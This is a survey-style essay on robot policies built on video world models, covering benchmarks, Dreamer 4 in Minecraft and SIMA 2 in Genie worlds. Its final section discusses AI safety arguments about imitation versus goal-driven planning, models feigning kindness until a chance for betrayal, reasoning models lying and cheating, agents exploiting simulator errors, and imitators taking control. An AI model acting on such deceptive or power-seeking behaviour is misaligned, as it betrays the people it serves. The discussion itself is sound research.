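Ye and colleagues report that most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video, which the robot then followed faithfully. They conclude that better video models will make better robots. The comparison of model sizes is consistent with this, but a larger network could also improve the actions directly rather than through better video. The close match between the videos and the robot's movements gives the conclusion less support than it seems to, because a model that generated its videos to suit its actions would produce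 the same match.

### The October 2026 systems

*Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of models generating wrong videos. The system, VPP2, was developed mainly by the company Robotera and Tsinghua University, and it also builds on a 14-billion-parameter Wan model. The work focuses mostly on video. Each training clip shows a robot or person performing one complete subtask, and a detailed caption describes which hand moves, how it moves and which object it handles.

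An automated judge checked whether videos generated from 50 human-hand prompts and 50 robot prompts followed their instructions. VPP2's videos passed 80% of the time for human hands and 90% for robots. Videos from a version trained on fixed-length clips, which might stop halfway through a subtask, passed 48% and 42% of the time.

Guo's team next compressed video generation into a single step and added a 0.9-billion-parameter action expert that reads the video network's internal state. VPP2 needs about 0.22 seconds to produce two seconds of actions. In the team's own tests on a real two-armed ALOHA robot, it averaged 58.5% over ten categories without task-specific training. π0.5 averaged 40.0%, and Fast-WAM, a WAM that skips video generation when deployed, averaged 20.5%. The team had trained both on the ALOHA recordings in VPP2's training data.

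OpenWAM's developers at Stanford were more interested in comparing designs. Yu and colleagues joined a 5-billion-parameter video expert to a 2-billion-parameter action expert and trained four versions that differ only in the order of generation and in what the tokens can read. (Another group's OpenWAM, released a month earlier, is a different system.)

| What the model generates | LIBERO, four groups of tasks | Three real two-armed tasks |
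|---|---|---|
| Video, then actions | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Actions, then video | 96.8% | not reported |
| Both together | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| Both, with no link between future video and actions | 98.0% | not reported |

The version with no link in either direction did better than two of the three linked versions. The video model's earlier training mattered far more than the order. On the longest LIBERO tasks, the video-first model succeeded 68.4% of the time when it started from the original Wan and 97.8% when it started from a Wan model that had first been trained to predict robot video in time order.

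### Removing the predicted future

If the actions don't need the video on familiar tasks, developers can save computing time by leaving it out. GigaWorld-Policy generates actions without using the video, then generates video based on those actions. Skipping the video at deployment therefore doesn't change what the robot does. Fast-WAM also predicts video during training and skips it at deployment. Both papers argue that video prediction is mainly useful during training, and report success rates close to those of slower WAMs.

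Zhou and colleagues show that this conclusion depends on the test. They trained two versions of the same 5-billion-parameter model on the same data, one that could use the future video to generate actions and one that could not.

| Test, in simulation | Actions read the future | Actions do not |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, objects and so on | 67.72% | 53.75% |
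| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, with video but no recorded actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

In the last row, the video expert learned the new tasks from clips, but the action expert never received the corresponding commands, so it could perform the tasks only by using the video expert's predictions. It succeeded most of the time. When it had no access to those predictions, the clips barely helped.

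Zhou's team then tested how much of the future the robot needs. In the version that reads the future, they stopped the video expert after the first of its ten denoising steps, so the future part of its input was still pure noise. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this single step beat the version without a future by 8 to 90 percentage points, depending on the test. Running the other nine steps added at most 1.8 points and sometimes reduced success.

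This is less strange than it sounds. The network learns to predict ε − y, the difference between the noise ε and the true future y. When the input is pure noise it contains no clue about y, so the best possible prediction is

ε − E[y | o, l].

To predict accurately in one pass, the network must estimate the average of the likely futures, given the current image and the instruction. If 80% of likely clips show the handle and 20% show the rim, the prediction after one pass is still a mix of the two.

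Zhou's system, Simple-WAM, uses this single pass and takes 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for full denoising. On a real two-armed robot, it learned a new sorting task from video without action labels and succeeded 87.8% of the time. The version with full denoising succeeded 68.9% of the time, and the version that doesn't predict the future succeeded 10.0% of the time.

Some one-pass models predict a specific future rather than an average. *iWAM* (2026) uses a video model trained to turn noise into a particular clip in one step. During training, the researchers find the noise that corresponds to each recorded future and teach the action expert to read the network's activity for that noise. At deployment, the robot draws fresh noise, which can select a future involving the handle or one involving the rim, even though the system never generates the frames. VPP2's compressed generator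 also turns each noise sample into one specific future.

Predicted futures also helped in other experiments, but by very different amounts. In *PLaW-VLA* (2026), a system that predicts learned features instead of frames, hiding all the predictions lowered success on LIBERO from 97.40% to 93.05%. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) added features of the future to Fast-WAM and raised its success under changed conditions from 53.6% to 58.5%. Combining those features with an extra training signal based on compressed codes for actions raised success to 76.7%, while the signal alone gave 54.8%.

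Video training is also useful in itself. *MoWAM* (2026) found that its robot, which predicts only motion when deployed, still needed a video model that had learned during training how the scene would change.

### Corrupting and replacing it

Tang and colleagues, a group led by Samsung researchers, altered the predicted future as the robot ran, without changing their trained policies. Mixing in noise at strengths of up to 50% changed the actions by less than 1% and did not substantially affect success. But reversing the order of the future frames lowered success by 6 to 11 points on familiar simulated tasks and by 24 to 32 points under changed conditions.

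The predicted video can influence the actions, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Tang's team conclude that the order of events matters more than their exact content. That may be too strong, because half-strength noise leaves much of the content intact, and a reversed future might disrupt the policies only because they never saw one in training. Neither change replaces one sensible future with another, such as grasping a rim instead of a handle.

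Yu and colleagues come closer to doing that. In simulation, they trained the video predictor on four new tasks and connected it to an IDM that they had trained on other tasks and then frozen. This IDM received only the current image, the robot's joint positions and the predicted future. Its training data included alternative actions tried from the same starting points, as well as successful demonstrations. The combination succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the policy before adaptation. Only the video predictor had trained on the new tasks, so the information about where to move must have come from its predictions.

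An IDM that also received the instruction and the robot's history did worse, at 47.0%. When trained on demonstrations alone, it failed every attempt at two of the four tasks. Apparently, it used the extra information to learn routines for the old tasks and kept following them when the video showed something else.

Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed such conflicts in *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*. In one familiar task, their video model predicted the wrong future, but the robot still made the correct, memorised movement. In an unfamiliar task, the predicted video was right, but the robot followed a familiar path instead. To measure reliance on the video, they divided the attention that the action tokens give to future frames by the attention they give to the current frame. This ratio was higher in successful runs. It rose while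 the robot was selecting an object or destination and fell during the grasp. Attention does not prove influence, but the pattern makes sense because grasping depends on where the object is now.

These conflicts are hard to reconcile with DreamZero, whose actions follow its generated video even when the video is wrong. The training data may explain the difference. LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations of each task, which a model can memorise, while DreamZero's operators seldom repeated a task, so the model had fewer fixed routines to fall back on.

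Findings about noise also conflict. Mishra's team got its best results from partly denoised video and poor results from pure noise, which had worked very well for Zhou's team. The two teams used different models and tests, and neither team's experiments explain the discrepancy.

### What this means for human behaviour

If the actions follow one sampled future, as with OpenWAM's frozen IDM, the video model's biases carry over to the robot much as they do in the two-stage pipeline. With Simple-WAM, the influence is less direct. The action expert receives an expectation that combines both grasps and has to choose one. It learned to do so from robot recordings, so the teleoperators' habits can determine which grasp it chooses.

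GigaWorld-Policy and Fast-WAM generate no video at deployment, so the robot has no prediction to act out. Human behaviour in web video can then influence the robot's actions only through learned features, the internal description of a scene that the network built up while learning to predict video. These features may still encode that people pick up a mug by its handle. But the commands in the training data come from teleoperators, and if they always picked up mugs by the rim, the policy would learn to do the same. The features would influence the actions more in tasks that no teleoperator had recorded, but Zhou's version without a future almost always failed at those.

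A single system can also depend on its video more in some situations than in others. Tang's reversal test hurt performance about three to four times as much under changed conditions as on familiar tasks. Habits learned from watching people are therefore most likely to show up when a robot attempts something its teleoperators did not demonstrate, provided it can do the task at all.

### How much of the pretraining survives?

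All of this assumes that the video model retains what it learned from the web. Guo and colleagues report that adding action components carelessly can substantially damage a video model's ability to generalise. They rely mainly on Mishra and colleagues, who tested released models on LIBERO tasks that recombine familiar parts. For example, a robot that had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and a bowl on a cabinet might have to put the cream cheese on the cabinet.

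| Policy | Familiar tasks | Recombined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, a VLA | 96.9% | 26.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 10.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 9.4% |
| DiT4DiT, another WAM | 98.6% | 6.4% |
| Mishra's system | 94.0% | 59.4% |
| VPP2, tested by its developers | 98.8% | 63.9% |

Three WAMs with near-perfect scores on familiar tasks did worse than a VLA on new combinations, so starting from a video model doesn't guarantee better generalization. But the table doesn't show that the action components caused the worse results, because the systems also differ in their video training and in whether they use the predicted future to generate actions.

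The proposed remedies conflict too. In the early stages of action training, VPP2's developers froze the video network's original weights and trained only a small set of added weights. Mishra's team found that such restricted updates tend to preserve more of the original model. But Ye and colleagues got worse results when they tried them on DreamZero, so they retrained the whole diffusion network instead.

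Even VPP2 generalises less well than its recombination score suggests. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, it succeeded 32.26% of the time overall, ahead of the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra at 22.48%. On the part that tests instructions not seen in training, VPP2 succeeded only 4.08% of the time, compared with 31.00% for GPT-6 Astra.

Poor generalisation can mean that robot training erased what the video model had learned, or that the model kept this knowledge but the actions don't reflect it. In Mishra's example, the video was correct and the movement was wrong, so the knowledge had survived. Comparing the video with the movement would also work for human habits, such as picking up a mug by its handle. If a WAM's video still shows this but the robot's arm reaches for the rim, the video model has kept the habit but the actions don't reflect it.

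## How does an agent act inside an interactive world model?

In an interactive world model, the agent observes the current frame and sends an action, the model generates the next frame or frames, and the cycle repeats. The agent therefore decides how to grasp a mug, for example.

The probability of a whole episode is a product over its steps:

p(episode | o₀, g) = Π π(a_t | o_≤t, g) × p(o_{t+1} | o_≤t, a_≤t).

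Here o_≤t and a_≤t are the frames and actions up to step t, and g is the goal. In the two-stage pipeline, the goal appears only in the video term. In an interactive world model, it appears only in the policy π, and the video term predicts the result of each action. If a policy takes the mug by the rim nine times out of ten, a good world model will show a rim grasp just as often, even if almost everyone in its training video used the handle. Having fewer rim grasps to learn from may make the model less accurate about them, but it doesn't make the agent reach for the handle.

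### Vague actions

This separation holds only if the actions are specific. A model that receives no action can do no better than average over what people usually do:

p(o′ | o) = Σ p_people(a | o) × p(o′ | o, a),

with the sum over actions a. It is then an ordinary video generator again, human prior included. Vague actions have some of the same effect. Hou and colleagues count language instructions as high-level actions, and a world model that receives only "pick up the mug" has to fill in the grasp itself. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model, as accepting only camera movements and one generic "interact" button. Pressing that button beside a mug would leave the model to decide how the hand takes hold.

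A weak model may generate changes that the agent's actions didn't cause, even when it receives those actions exactly. In Oasis, a playable imitation of the video game Minecraft, a person placed a few blocks and large structures they hadn't built soon appeared. Hafner and colleagues attribute this "autocompletion" to poor modeling of the game's mechanics. A model that defaults to generating what players usually build would also behave this way.

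### Dreamer 4

Hafner and colleagues built Dreamer 4 to learn Minecraft without playing it. Players dig up blocks and turn them into tools. A wooden pickaxe digs the stone for a stone pickaxe, which digs the ore for an iron pickaxe, which can dig diamonds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. Dreamer 4 learned only from a fixed dataset that OpenAI had collected for VPT, which contained 2,541 hours of play by contractors and recorded every key press and mouse movement.

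In the first phase of training, a model with 2 billion parameters learns to predict video from past frames and actions. It generates 21 frames a second on one GPU, slightly faster than the game runs, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds. A person playing inside the generated game completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis.

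The same network then learns to act. Given one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, it learns to imitate the contractors' actions from stretches of play in which they achieved one of those tasks. It also learns to predict rewards, which come from events logged in the recordings. To keep the task from influencing the video predictions, Hafner's team gives the video part of the network no access to the task and trains it on ordinary stretches of play in this phase. Training it on the successful stretches would make its predictions too optimistic.

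In the last phase, which Hafner and colleagues call imagination training, the policy trains inside the world model. Each imagined episode starts from a recorded situation. The policy acts, the world model generates what happens next, and the reward predictor scores it. Another output, the value, estimates the future reward from each state, counting a reward 12 seconds away about half as much as an immediate one. Training makes an action more likely if its result was at least as high as this estimate, and less likely otherwise.

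### The penalty for leaving human play

The objective does penalise departure from the cloned human policy. Hafner and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after cloning, π_prior, and minimise

½ · mean_bad ln π(a|s) − ½ · mean_good ln π(a|s) + 0.3 · mean KL[π(·|s) ‖ π_prior(·|s)],

where s is an imagined state. The last term is the penalty. The KL divergence in it is

KL[π ‖ π_prior] = Σ π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / π_prior(a|s) ).

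Suppose a clone takes the mug by the handle 80% of the time and by the rim 20%. A new policy that always used the handle would add 0.07 to the loss, and one that always used the rim would add 0.48. Always choosing a motion that the clone makes one time in a thousand would add 2.07, and the penalty for a motion the clone never makes is infinite. So the agent incurs a small penalty for specialising in one of the things people do and a much larger one for inventing something new. The original version of the method measured the divergence in the opposite direction, so the penalty for never using the handle would have been infinite.

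The first two terms depend only on whether an action was good or bad, not on how good it was, so a shortcut that earns ten times the reward doesn't counteract the penalty ten times as strongly.

Human play would constrain the agent even without the penalty, because the policy starts imagination training as a copy of the behavior-cloned policy and learns only from actions it tries. It therefore rarely discovers the value of anything the contractors never did.

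However, the penalty compares the policy with the clone one action at a time, and the agent takes 20 actions a second. If the two differ by an average of only 0.01 nats per action, the total over the 24,000 actions of a diamond hunt is 240 nats. Each keypress could therefore be ordinary for its situation while the agent followed a strategy that no contractor had used. Hafner and colleagues did not compare Dreamer 4 with an agent trained without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on its behaviour is unknown.

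### What imagination training added

Each agent then played 1,000 episodes of the real game in new worlds, each lasting 60 minutes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item.

| Item | Cloned from scratch | Cloned from a vision-language model | Cloned from the world model | After imagination training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
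| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Imagination training helped considerably with the hard items but made no difference to the easy ones. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Hafner and colleagues emphasise the diamond result as the first from recorded data alone, but it is based on seven episodes, so the iron pickaxe result is better evidence. For the pickaxe, learning to predict video before cloning raised the success rate from 0.6% to 16.9%, which was a larger improvement than the imagination training that followed.

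Much of the agent's strategy in these tests came from a list of 25 instructions written by the researchers, rather than from cloning or reinforcement learning. The agent worked through the list in order, starting with ten logs and ending with diamonds. Without task instructions, the policy cloned from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes. Rewards influence the agent's behavior mostly over seconds, so the list had to provide the plan for the full hour.

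OpenAI's VPT agent is also a poor comparison because it received no instructions. But the lack of instructions doesn't explain the whole gap, since the world-model clone made a wooden pickaxe 77.3% of the time without them. VPT never made one in these tests, although it had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube play, about a hundred times as much as the clone.

Hafner and colleagues also tested how many action labels a world model needs. They trained it on all the video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours of it. On one measure of image accuracy, the model closed 85% of the gap between a model trained with no actions and one trained with all of them, and on another it closed the whole gap. With 10 hours of actions, it closed 53% and 75%. In another run, they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and the model still closed 76% and 80% of the gap in two strange-looking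 regions where its training video had no action labels.

The diamond agent, however, used all the labels. Unlabelled video can improve the predictions, but cloning requires recorded actions. If developers trained such a system on web video plus a few hundred labelled hours, the people in the web video would mostly influence the simulated world, and the agent would learn its habits from whoever recorded the labelled hours.

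### SIMA 2 in Genie's worlds

Dreamer 4 keeps the world model and the policy in one network. Google DeepMind has also paired two separately trained systems. Genie 3 generates a world from a text prompt or a starting image, and SIMA 2, a video game agent, moves through it. The simulation receives the agent's actions but not its goals, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*.

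The agent in *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small multimodal language model. It receives video frames and an instruction, and outputs text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. Most of the gameplay data used to fine-tune it came from people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, while others followed live instructions from a second person. The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on game tasks.

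Gemini's general training was not enough to play the games well. Without the fine-tuning, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 2 therefore learned to move mainly from people playing games such as Goat Simulator 3, which is a poor guide to how people act in real life. The language model contributes more to interpreting instructions. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, SIMA 2 first reasoned in text that this meant the red one.

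SIMA 2 can also practise in Genie 3 without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts. After it practised in city scenes, with tasks like finding a lollipop in a candy store, its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

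The same kind of Gemini judge produced both the training signal and these test scores, so some of the gain could come from learning what the judge rewards. A second experiment, in a Viking survival game called ASKA that wasn't in the earlier training, gives firmer evidence. After similar practice, the agent got much further through the game's sequence of tools and buildings and built a shelter within an hour. The SIMA Team had adjusted the judge's rubric for this experiment to match people's preferences between pairs of recordings. The rubric rewards finishing the task without unnecessary actions, so it reflects human opinions about success but doesn't require the agent to move as a person would.

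Google DeepMind released Genie 4, the current version of the world model, to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026. Its scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. The published SIMA 2 experiments used Genie 3, but DeepMind suggests such agents could also be trained in Genie 4's worlds.

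Genie 4 users can type changes to the scene while it runs, which makes it harder to separate the world from the agent. *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, in The Free Press Journal, reports an experiment in which a Gemini 4 Argon model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. If a step is as vague as "pick up the mug", Genie 4 must determine the movement, even though Gemini chose the step.

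### The Interactive World Simulator

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed et al., 2026) uses a generated world to record demonstrations. A person moves a controller as if grasping a mug, and a screen shows a robot arm grasping one, although there is no real mug on the table. The system saves the generated frames with the person's commands, and an ordinary policy can then learn from them by behavior cloning.

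Each task has its own small world model (the one for mugs takes up 176 megabytes), trained on about 600 short recordings of a real two-armed robot. One person took around six hours to collect the recordings for each task. The simulator runs at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, and its picture remains stable for more than ten minutes, though it may not remain correct for that long. Wang and colleagues compared the generated video with real recordings over runs of 19.2 seconds, and their model was more accurate than four others, including a community version of Dreamer 4.

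They then trained four kinds of policy on 100 demonstrations per task, either all generated or all real, and tested them on the real robot. The table shows the average task scores they report for three of the four, as percentages of the maximum.

| Policy | Generated demonstrations | Real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| ACT | 76.2 | 73.6 |
| π0.5 | 73.1 | 88.8 |

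Wang and colleagues call the results comparable. This is reasonable for the first two policies, whose differences are small given ten real trials per task and data mix, but generous for π0.5, which lost almost 16 points.

The simulator was also useful for testing policies before running them on the robot. Across four tasks, scores in simulation correlated with real scores at 0.85 to 0.99, although policies tended to do slightly better in simulation on three of the tasks.

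### Who supplies the human prior?

Some agents learn inside a world model without human demonstrations. Given only the game and rewards set by people, Dreamer 3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, learned Minecraft by playing the real game and practising in a world model trained on its own experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps. Dreamer 3 had an easier interface than Dreamer 4, with a list of the items it held and simplified crafting commands, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

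| Agent | What it learned to act from | Human prior over its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | rewards in the real game | none from demonstrations |
| Dreamer 4 after cloning | contractors' recorded play | the contractors' habits |
| Dreamer 4 after imagination training | the clone, then predicted rewards | the same habits, weakened by reward and held in place by the penalty |
| SIMA 2 in Genie 3 | players' recordings, rewards and Gemini's training data | players' habits of movement and a language model's reading of the instruction |
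| Policy from the Interactive World Simulator | commands from a person using the simulator | that person's habits |

None of these entries comes from the world model. In principle, developers could start a cloned policy and a reward-trained one from the same frame of the same generated kitchen, and only the cloned policy would have any particular tendency to take the mug by its handle. Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to exploit errors in the generated world in ways that need not resemble human behaviour.

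### Simulated people

The generated kitchen may contain people. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes a post in which Google DeepMind calls its simulation of people Genie 4's "most dramatic leap". These characters move, talk and react to what happens around them. One might be a cook who always takes mugs by the handle and steps aside for anyone carrying something hot. The world model would have learned these habits from video of people, so a human prior is present, but it shapes the cook's actions rather than the agent's.

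For the agent, the cook is part of the environment, like a door or a rolling ball. Write b for the cook's next movement. The world model's prediction is then

p(o′ | o, a) = Σ p(b | o, a) × p(o′ | o, a, b),

with the sum over the cook's possible movements. The agent's policy π(a | o, g) is a separate factor. A better video model makes p(b | o, a) more lifelike, which leaves the agent's own probabilities as they were.

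The simulated cook can still affect what the agent learns. An agent rewarded for fetching mugs quickly may learn to charge through the doorway because the cook steps aside. The more reliably the cook does this, the better charging works. If collisions reduce the reward, the agent may instead learn to wait its turn, but it waits because that earns more reward, and it may stop if the reward changes.

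An agent in a kitchen generated by a world model could copy a cook it sees there if its own training encouraged that. A policy built on a language model might treat the cook's behaviour as a hint about how to behave in that kitchen, or a developer might add a reward for behaving like the people nearby.

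## Does acting out a generated video amount to imitating people?

In a hypothetical example, a wheeled robot is sent to buy ice cream from a kiosk with a queue. Its video generator was trained on footage of people joining the back of queues, so it generates a clip of the robot doing the same, and an inverse dynamics model (IDM) turns the clip into wheel commands. The robot waits its turn, although the system has no objective of being fair or avoiding people's anger. A planner with an equally good model of people might drive the robot straight to the front because it has learned that people step aside for robots.

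Both machines could have learned from the same film. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has written at length about why two such systems would behave so differently. He and his main critics discuss language models and brains, not robots that act out generated video, so applying their arguments to such robots is an inference.

### From watching to doing

Language models begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of a text. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, points out how odd the result is. If people wrote "a" in a certain context, the network becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. A fact about what someone else did has turned directly into something the model does, which Byrnes calls a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". Let p(x | c) be the model's estimate of the probability that a person would write x after the text c.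 The model's policy for writing is then simply

π(x | c) = p(x | c).

Acting out a generated video is output-space imitation, in which the system predicts what a person would do and then does it. The system doesn't need to have the goal of resembling people.

Byrnes argues that brains have no such shortcut. Someone watching another person predicts sights and sounds, but to act she has to send commands to her own muscles, and Byrnes sees no straightforward way to translate those predictions into commands. In his view, people imitate each other because they want to. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

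Byrnes's main example is a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer learns that Ahmed gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds him being there. She now knows that she could queue too and what would happen if she did, but she has no reason to do it unless she already wants ice cream, just as seeing water run off a cliff doesn't make anyone want to jump. Most people do pick up some motivation from watching others because they care about fitting in, but Byrnes thinks this comes from human social instincts that an AI would lack by default.

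A planner is like an observer without those instincts. It picks the action a that maximises

Σ p(o′ | o, a) × U(o′),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o′ and U is the value it assigns to each. Film of people makes the predictions p more accurate but leaves U alone. To put invented numbers on the queue, suppose an ice cream is worth 10 points and each minute of waiting costs 1. Queueing takes six minutes and scores 4, while pushing in takes one minute and scores 9. The planner pushes in even if 98% of the people in its training video queued. A system that samples from what people do would queue 98% of the time. A penalty of more than 5 points for being shouted at would make the planner queue as well, but only when someone is there to shout.

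### Why language models are mostly not ruthless

Writing about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes points out that random actions almost never achieve anything difficult. When an AI does, there must be an explanation, and he knows of two that work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the system searches for actions that will achieve its goal. Such a search uses any means available, so he expects the system to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent that. The other is imitation of skilled people, who mostly aren't ruthless. When a commenter asked how he knew there were only two, he added conventional programming, which he doubts could lead to superintelligence.

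He thinks about 99% of language models' competence comes from imitation. As an illustration, he guesses that an untrained network might produce a correct version of a hard mathematical proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, tuning on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Measured in doublings of the probability, pretraining contributes about 156 and later training about 8, so pretraining's share by his own guesses is 95%, not 99%. This share also depends heavily on the guess for the pretrained network. If its probability were 10⁻³⁰, later training would contribute about 60% of the doublings.

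Byrnes uses this to explain why the models of 2025 seemed nice and mostly were. People who behave kindly in internet text are seldom preparing a betrayal, so a model that imitates them is seldom preparing one either. Training on human feedback then removes a lot of grumpy and incoherent behaviour. It cannot distinguish sincere kindness from kindness that lasts only until there is a good opportunity for betrayal, so it leaves the ratio between them about the same. Training on checkable answers rewards success by whatever means, and he thinks this shifts the ratio toward the insincere kind. He supports this last claim with a theoretical argument and reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones, which is rather thin evidence.

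### Critics on both sides

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter give a shorter argument for the safety of imitation. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell apart from a person, whereas training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from one.

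Most of the arguments Cohen and Hutter try to rebut involve one part of the imitator taking control of the rest. In one version, which they trace to a 2008 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, good prediction requires choices about what to think about. Those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to reach with control of the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that this inner chooser would have no reason to believe its choices affect the world, because in its experience they have only affected a computation. It must understand the outside world to predict people, but a model in which its choices affect only the computation is simpler than one that also describes how they affect the outside world.

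Both parts of the argument are weaker for a robot. The training loss for a video generator rewards accurate frames and doesn't measure whether the robot's eventual behaviour could pass for a person's. The generator may also be less isolated from its training data. A generator trained on finished recordings had no influence on them, as the argument requires. But if developers keep training it on footage of its own robot, its earlier clips helped to cause the frames it now has to predict, and a good model of that footage might include this causal connection.

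In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) objects to the word "imitation" itself. He asks whether predicting internet text can require more than human intelligence. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it from left to right has to factor each product. Prediction can therefore require abilities that the writer never used, and Yudkowsky would be surprised if a network trained for it ended up thinking as people do.

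Similarly, a woman filmed in a kitchen walks straight to the cupboard that holds her mugs because she remembers putting them there. To predict her path, a video model has to work out which cupboard it is from the look of the room.

Byrnes replies that Yudkowsky is thinking of human prediction, in which we expect something and then separately decide what to do about it, and that a pretrained language model has no second step. He concedes that models can generalise in ways no person would. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests, because Yudkowsky's is about the abilities a network needs internally and Byrnes's is about what it outputs. A video model that used superhuman ability to infer where the mugs were would still generate a woman walking to a cupboard. The trouble would come from something that used that ability for another purpose.

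Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, has retracted a more confident version of the view that prediction is safe. He had told a public audience that language models are only simulators, that a little fine-tuning would not move them far from that, and that developers could therefore safely turn them into superhuman helpers. He still thinks this was roughly right about the models he had seen, but says he was wrong to assume it would remain true of a model that could do superhuman research. He argues that such a model must overcome obstacles that nobody has met before, which requires choosing actions because of the outcomes it expects. Once a model can do this, he argues, it hardly matters how lightly developers tuned it.

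A commenter answered that being able to pursue goals doesn't imply having one fixed goal in every situation. Gillen considers goals that change with the situation unstable. For example, people who drop everything whenever they see ice cream will notice that this interferes with their other plans and try to stop.

Several commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* think human-like goals could survive a lot of further training. One suggests that reinforcement learning applied to a language model might produce a consequentialist with human-like goals, because the model starts from imitation of people. Another puts the odds above 50% that developers can keep such a system decent if they continue training its character while it learns. Byrnes responds with a thought experiment about millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. He argues that to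 build new sciences, they would have to choose which ideas to keep by their results, and that over the centuries this selection would dilute whatever the models had taken from people.

The second commenter replied that people also learn from results all their lives, but they interpret what happens through the values they already have, which often reinforces those values. No experiment comes close to the sealed world, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about learning. Byrnes says he would definitely be confused to see a good-natured system trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no pretraining.

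The dispute matters for robots only if they keep learning. Nothing weakens the human prior of a robot that acts out clips with fixed weights, but a robot that trains on its own successes goes through a small version of the process Byrnes describes.

### VPT and the easy case

OpenAI's VPT (2022) showed that a model can learn to imitate people by watching them play a video game almost as directly as it can from text. OpenAI first trained an inverse dynamics model on contractors' recorded Minecraft play to infer their inputs from the picture. It then ran this model over unlabelled footage of other people playing and trained a policy to output the inferred inputs. Commenters on *OpenAI's Sora is an agent* (2024) found the same steps in an OpenAI patent. One thought it was a plan to turn OpenAI's new video generator into an agent, until others recognised it as the VPT work.

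The difficulty that Byrnes raises does not arise here because the players and the agent have the same body, a figure they move with the same keys. For any moment of footage, there is a correct answer to which keys the player pressed, and the agent can press them too.

VPT's IDM labeled real footage for training, so it never had to decode an impossible motion, and an occasional wrong label among very many did little harm. A robot that acts out a generated clip runs its IDM while it is working, on frames that may show impossible motions, and the arm carries out any wrong command.

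| System | What it predicts | How a prediction becomes an action | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | the next piece of text | it outputs the text | shared: people also wrote text |
| VPT | the player's next inputs | it presses the same keys | shared: same keys and figure |
| Robot acting out a clip | the next frames | an IDM infers the commands | usually different |
| Planner with a model of people | the result of each possible action | it picks the result it values most | irrelevant |

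### Could a video generator play a game?

When OpenAI announced its text-to-video model Sora in 2024, it reported that Sora could control the player in Minecraft "with a basic policy", but that player existed only in the generated footage. *OpenAI’s Sora is an agent* proposes a way to connect Sora to the real game without further training. Sora receives one second of real play, with a virtual keyboard at the bottom of the screen whose keys turn black when pressed. It then predicts the next tenth of a second, and the keys that turn black in its prediction are held down in the real game for a tenth of a second. The new frames are added to the clip, and the process repeats. The prompt "building a house" should make Sora press the keys that people press when building a house.

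The keyboard is visible in the video, so the action can be read directly from a predicted frame, much as it can from a predicted word. To make the choice more reliable, the post suggests generating several possible videos and taking the most common opening key presses. Choosing the presses that led to the best house would be planning instead. Nobody in the discussion had access to Sora, so the scheme went untested.

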